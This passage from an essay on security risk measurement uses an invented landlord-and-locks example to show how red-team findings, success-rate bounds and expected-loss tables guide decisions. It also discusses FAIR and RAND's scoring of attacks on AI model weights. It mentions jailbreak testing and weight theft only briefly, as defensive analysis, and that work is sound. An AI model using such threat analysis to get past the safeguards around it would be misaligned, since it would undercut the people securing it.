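If all 60 trials fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 5%. A single failed attempt rules out almost nothing. The same rule gave the 0.3% limits for nuclear plants, based on 1,000 plant-years, and for random jailbreaks, based on 1,000 candidates.

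The rule works only for independent trials that resemble the attacks in question. Sixty attempts by one person with the same pick on the same lock are closer to one trial than to 60. If 60 students fail to open a lock, that is little evidence that a locksmith would fail. When some trials succeed and others run out of time, the report should include both, since the average time of the successes alone makes the bypass look faster than it is.

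Red teams also differ from real attackers, and these differences can make a bypass look easier or harder than it would be in a real attack. The owner often gives the team plans or other inside information, which saves it time. A burglar may lack that information, but a dishonest employee may have more. Team members carry a letter from the owner to show any guards who stop them, so they can take risks that would frighten someone who faces prison. But their contract usually forbids them to bribe a cleaner or threaten a guard.

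Testers also differ from real attackers in motive. Testers are paid to work on this lock, whereas a thief who finds it difficult can try the next door. A spy who wants one document may come back every week for six months, long after the testers' contract has ended. A report should therefore state what the team knew, what the rules prohibited and when the team had to stop. Even then, the test can't measure how often anyone would try, because the owner arranged the attempts.

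### One lock, two findings

Suppose a landlord rents out 200 offices that all have the same model of lock. A tester takes eight minutes to pick one of the locks and reports that the lock can be picked. The figures in this example are invented.

The landlord pays for more tests. Sixty untrained volunteers each get a $30 set of picks, an instructional video and 10 minutes with a lock, and none opens it. Twelve locksmiths get 15 minutes each, and 11 succeed. The 95% range for the locksmiths' success rate is 62% to nearly 100%.

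Over five years, or 1,000 office-years, the landlord has recorded 20 thefts by casual thieves. The thief walked through an unlocked door in 15 of them and used a crowbar in the other five. Picking a lock would leave the office locked and undamaged, and nobody has reported a theft like that. By the 3/n rule, up to 3/20, or 15%, of casual thieves might still pick locks.

Most tenants have only laptops and some cash to lose. One tenant, an engineering firm, is preparing a bid for a large contract, and a rival might pay somebody to copy it. The records don't help estimate how often this happens, because a spy who photographs a document leaves it where it was. Three advisers who know the industry put the chance of such an attempt at 0.1% to 2% a year.

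| | Casual thief | Hired professional |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Laptops and cash | A secret copy of the bid |
| Loss to the tenant | $3,000–$10,000 | $2 million |
| Budget | Under $50 and ten minutes | $5,000–$20,000 and two weeks |
| Skill and access | Untrained, walks in during the day | A locksmith's skill, comes at night |
| Discovery cost | None, as videos explain the method | None |
| Repeat cost | $30 for picks and 20–100 hours of practice | The fee and 4–15 minutes at the door |
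| Success rate when picking | 0–5% without practice | 62–100% |
| Chance of being caught | 10–30% | 1–5% |
| Chance of an attempt in a year, per office | 1–6%, at most 15% of them by picking | 0.1–2% |
| Substitutes | Unlocked doors, a crowbar, another office | A cleaner's key, posing as a repairman |
| Recommendation | Keep the lock, make the door close itself | Replace the lock, add a safe and an alarm |

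With the highest figure in every range, the expected loss from a casual thief picking the lock is 6% × 15% × 5% × $10,000, or $4.50 per office per year. A lock that is much harder to pick costs $300 and lasts ten years, or $30 a year. Replacing all 200 locks would cost the landlord $60,000 and save the tenants at most $900 a year.

Unlocked doors are a much bigger problem. Fifteen thefts in 1,000 office-years, at about $6,000 each, cost an average of $90 per office per year. A device that closes and locks the door costs $150. If it prevents half of these thefts, it pays for itself in a little over three years.

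The engineering firm, by contrast, should buy a better lock, even though it would still lose the bid to most professionals who tried. Suppose the lock would lower the professional's chance of success only from 90% to 85%, because a cleaner's key would still work. It would then save an average of $100,000 per attempt (5% of $2 million), or $100 a year even with only one attempt in 1,000 years.

A safe for the documents and an alarm that summons guards would cost $900 a year. If they lower the professional's chance of success from 85% to 40%, they reduce the expected loss by $900,000 per attempt and break even at one attempt in 1,000 years. That is the advisers' lowest estimate, so all their estimates lead to the same advice, even though the highest is 20 times the lowest. The Open Group calls an estimate "usefully precise" when more precision wouldn't change the decision.

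The advice depends more on how well the safe and alarm work. If they lowered the chance of success by only 20 percentage points, they would break even at one attempt about every 440 years, which is within the advisers' range. The firm should therefore test how quickly the guards arrive next, rather than ask three more advisers about spies.

The landlord dates the finding November 2026 and will repeat the analysis if somebody steals from a locked, undamaged office, if a shop starts selling a tool that lets an unskilled person open these locks, or if a tenant acquires something valuable enough that a thief would pay a professional to open the lock.

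### Objections to putting numbers on attacks

Many people who see such a table first suspect that the numbers are made up, and they are often right about frequency. Derbyshire found that assessors can gather reliable data on weaknesses and damage but often rely on speculation to estimate the threat, with weak data or none. People also trust made-up numbers more than they should, especially after a simulation has drawn 10,000 random values from them.

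Somebody who calls a risk "medium" instead of giving numbers has still guessed how often attacks happen, but nobody can tell what the guess was. At the telecoms company Swisscom, staff tended to calculate verbal ratings inconsistently, according to ISACA's *How FAIR Risk Quantification Enables Information Security Decisions at Swisscom*. Numerical ranges can be checked. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 50 quantities that are later measured, about 45 of the ranges should contain the true value. If only 25 do, the expert is overconfident, and readers can adjust for that.

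FAIR's tidy structure is not evidence that its answers are right. Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* points out that a model must be judged by its predictions, however reasonable its assumptions look. It warns that people in fields where measurement is hard are tempted to accept plausible assumptions instead. If an attack is predicted to happen once in 500 years, the prediction can't be checked in time, but an analyst can use a break-even frequency instead, as for the nuclear plants and the engineering firm.

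It also helps to mark each figure as measured, recorded or judged. In the door example, the volunteers' success rate is measured, the number of casual thefts is recorded, and the number of spies is judged by the advisers. A reader who distrusts the advisers can replace their figure and keep the rest.

Attackers adapt, so last year's figures describe people who have since changed their methods. This is a weakness of FAIR as The Open Group describes it, because the standard assumes that the factors are independent of each other. A cheaper bypass both raises the success rate and attracts more people, so the analyst has to change the two figures together. The list of substitutes helps to predict which method attackers will try next. For example, if a new lock stops professionals from picking it, the report should already give the cost of obtaining a cleaner's key.

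Attackers also need resources to adapt, which helps explain why car theft was only partly displaced. Saying that attackers adapt, without giving the cost, leaves out the same information as saying that the lock can be picked.

The scores in both RAND reports hide uncertainty. The 2024 scores are a rounded centre of expert opinion, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. They disagreed widely about leaking signals and about whether attackers have a ready supply of unknown software flaws, but the table gives a single number for each. For the 2026 report, each expert answered yes or no to whether a method was feasible, and the team converted the totals to a five-point scale. A 5 might therefore mean that nearly all the experts thought an attack was feasible, rather than that it would nearly always work.

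Both reports describe the main disagreements in words. In 2026, some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielded buildings were worth the cost, while most experts from intelligence work thought them essential against states. A reader who knows this can ask which group has seen more of the relevant attacks. A better table would give the range of answers in each cell. Attack potential scores for smart cards would also be better with a range, because a reader who sees a total of 32 can't tell that another laboratory might have given 27.

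Finally, someone may find a cheap bypass at any time that makes the whole estimate worthless. Suppose a new $40 tool lets an untrained thief open the landlord's locks 80% of the time. If all casual thieves used it, the expected loss could reach 6% × 80% × $10,000, or $480 per office per year. That is more than 100 times the old figure for picking, so the landlord should then replace every lock.

The landlord may still have been right not to replace the locks in advance. If a locksmith can change all 200 in a month, the delay costs up to $40 per office, or more if the tool attracts new thieves. The finding includes what would change it, so the landlord knows to watch for such a tool and can agree on a price with the locksmith beforehand.

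This reply is much weaker when repairs are slow or the harm is permanent. Hyundai and Kia had millions of cars on the road when the videos appeared, and a company can't recall stolen model weights. Safeguard owners facing either problem should estimate how soon a cheap bypass might appear and pay for a margin of safety now. RAND advises readers to assume that capable attackers have methods the experts don't know about, so a low score for every known method doesn't prove that a safeguard is safe.

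### When a bare proof is enough

Sometimes the one-sentence report is enough. If the lock's maker advertises that nobody can pick it, the tester proves the maker wrong by picking it in eight minutes, no matter how much the attack costs or how rarely thieves would try it.

A bare proof is also informative when the bypass costs almost nothing to repeat. Suppose the tester had shown instead that anyone who measures one tenant's key can work out the shape of the landlord's master key and file it from a $5 blank. The demonstration alone would show that a person with little money or skill could open all 200 offices without leaving a mark. The landlord would still not know how many people might try, but should start changing the locks before commissioning a study to find out, because any tenant who hears about the method could use it that evening.
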